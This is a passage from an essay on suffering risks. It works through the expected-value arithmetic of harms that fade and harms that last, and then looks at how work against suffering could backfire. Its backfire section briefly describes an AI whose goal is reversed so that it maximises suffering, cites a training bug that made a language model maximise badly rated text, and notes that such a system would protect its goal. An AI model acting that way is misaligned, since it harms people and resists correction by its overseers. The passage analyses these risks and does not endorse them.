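### Adding up a harm that fades

A harm can matter without lasting forever. Suppose a regime causes a certain amount of suffering each year, and its effect halves every century. The total over all time is 100 ÷ ln 2, or about 144 years of suffering at the starting level. If we add a 1 per cent chance that the harm stays at its starting level for a million years, the expected total rises by about 10,000 years.

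The unlikely case therefore contributes about 70 times as much expected suffering as the likely one, and it would contribute more at any probability above about one in 6,900. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a cruel regime would fade within a few centuries should think that most of the expected suffering comes from the chance of being wrong. The same reasoning applies to the good that the group's rule might do.

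Fading harms can also grow in absolute terms. Suppose that the number of minds rises by 1 per cent a year for 1,000 years and then levels off, while the regime's effect on the proportion who suffer halves every century. The population grows by a factor of 2.7 per century, so the extra suffering increases by about 35 per cent each century until growth stops. By then it is about 20 times the starting level. Over all time, the extra suffering adds up to about 9,400 years at the starting level, compared with 144 years if the population had stayed constant.

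A terrible regime that fades after two centuries on one planet would probably not count as an s-risk, because its suffering would be small compared with the other suffering people could expect to influence. A terrible regime becomes an s-risk because it might last or spread, so the main thing to estimate is how likely that is. The average duration of such regimes is a poor guide, because a few cases are likely to matter more than all the others.

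The size of a harm shouldn't be discounted much either. Forethought argues that a wonderful society ten times as large doesn't seem anything like ten times as good, whereas a hell ten times as large plausibly is ten times as bad. If so, nobody can dismiss an enormous harm as only slightly worse than a large one. The calculation can still go wrong when the probabilities are tiny and mostly invented. Evidence about institutions and AI systems could raise or lower an estimated 1 per cent chance of permanence, but not an estimate of one in a quintillion.

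### When work against suffering backfires

The group's own work could be one of the early harms. DiGiovanni describes several ways in which attempts to reduce suffering might increase it.

- An AI system trained to care about suffering could end up with its goal reversed. Most failed attempts at alignment would produce a system that ignores suffering, but one that almost succeeds might produce a system that maximises it. This has happened on a small scale: OpenAI researchers wanted a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could.
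- People who learn to value more kinds of mind might create far more of them, and some of those minds would have miserable lives.
- Better methods of aligning AI with its users' aims would also work for malevolent users.
- Campaigns for giving priority to suffering might provoke rivals to campaign for the opposite, or encourage followers to act rashly on crude estimates of what would reduce it most.

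A mistake that fades does less damage than one that lasts, but if benefits fade at the same rate, washing out doesn't change whether the work is worth doing. Suppose a campaign has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a disaster and a 1 per cent chance of causing one ten times as bad. It does more harm than good in expectation, and that remains true if both effects shrink to a tenth of their size.

The balance is worse if the mistake lasts longer than the benefit. A treaty clause might lose half its influence every century, while an AI system with a reversed goal would have strong reason to protect that goal. Suppose the clause spares one unit of suffering a year at first. By the same arithmetic as before, even a one in 1,000 chance of causing one unit a year for a million years would mean an expected harm about seven times the benefit. The group could justify the work only if the clause also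 had a high enough chance of lasting. A 1 per cent chance of it lasting a million years at full strength would make the expected lasting benefits ten times the expected lasting harms. So the group mostly needs to compare the chance of a lasting success with the chance of a lasting mistake.

That comparison favours work that can't easily backfire. DiGiovanni suggests that efforts that target a few well-understood factors are generally less likely to backfire than broad ones, and considers research on preventing destructive conflict between AI systems arguably more robust than general alignment work. Research on preventing conflict doesn't require anyone to build a system whose main concern is suffering.

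The group could also arrange for its mistakes to wash out. Forethought suggests that major treaties, particularly those on digital rights and resources in space, should lapse unless governments renew them. A bad definition of a suffering mind would then expire without anyone having to defeat its supporters, but so would a good one. The group might do better to ask for a permanent ban on exploiting suffering minds, with a definition that governments must review every twenty years, if the other parties would agree to treat the two differently.

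### If both good and bad influence fade

If the sceptics are right about everything short of extinction, and no regime, rule or AI system keeps its influence for more than a few centuries, the group would lose its main reason for focusing on distant rather than present suffering. It should then judge each project by its effects over roughly the next two hundred years, because an influence that halves every century has three-quarters of its total effect in that time.

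Several projects would still look good. Work on factory farming helps animals that exist now or soon will, so the case for it doesn't depend on a forecast about the next million years. Getting the rule against creating suffering minds adopted would be worthwhile if developers are about to create such minds in large numbers. Stable democracies and less polarised politics would make it harder for malevolent people to take power, which would greatly benefit those who would otherwise have to live under them.

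The group could also help later people do the same work. DiGiovanni recommends writing down what is known about the causes of vast suffering, learning subjects such as game theory, history and machine learning, and encouraging norms of cooperation. People who live closer to a danger will know more about it than we do but have less time to prepare. This kind of help fades too, as movements lose members and knowledge goes out of date. But an influence that halves every century loses only about 16 per cent in 25 years. If each generation replaces that much, the protection never shrinks, even though the first generation's share of it keeps falling. That would be good enough for people who want less suffering and don't mind who prevents it.
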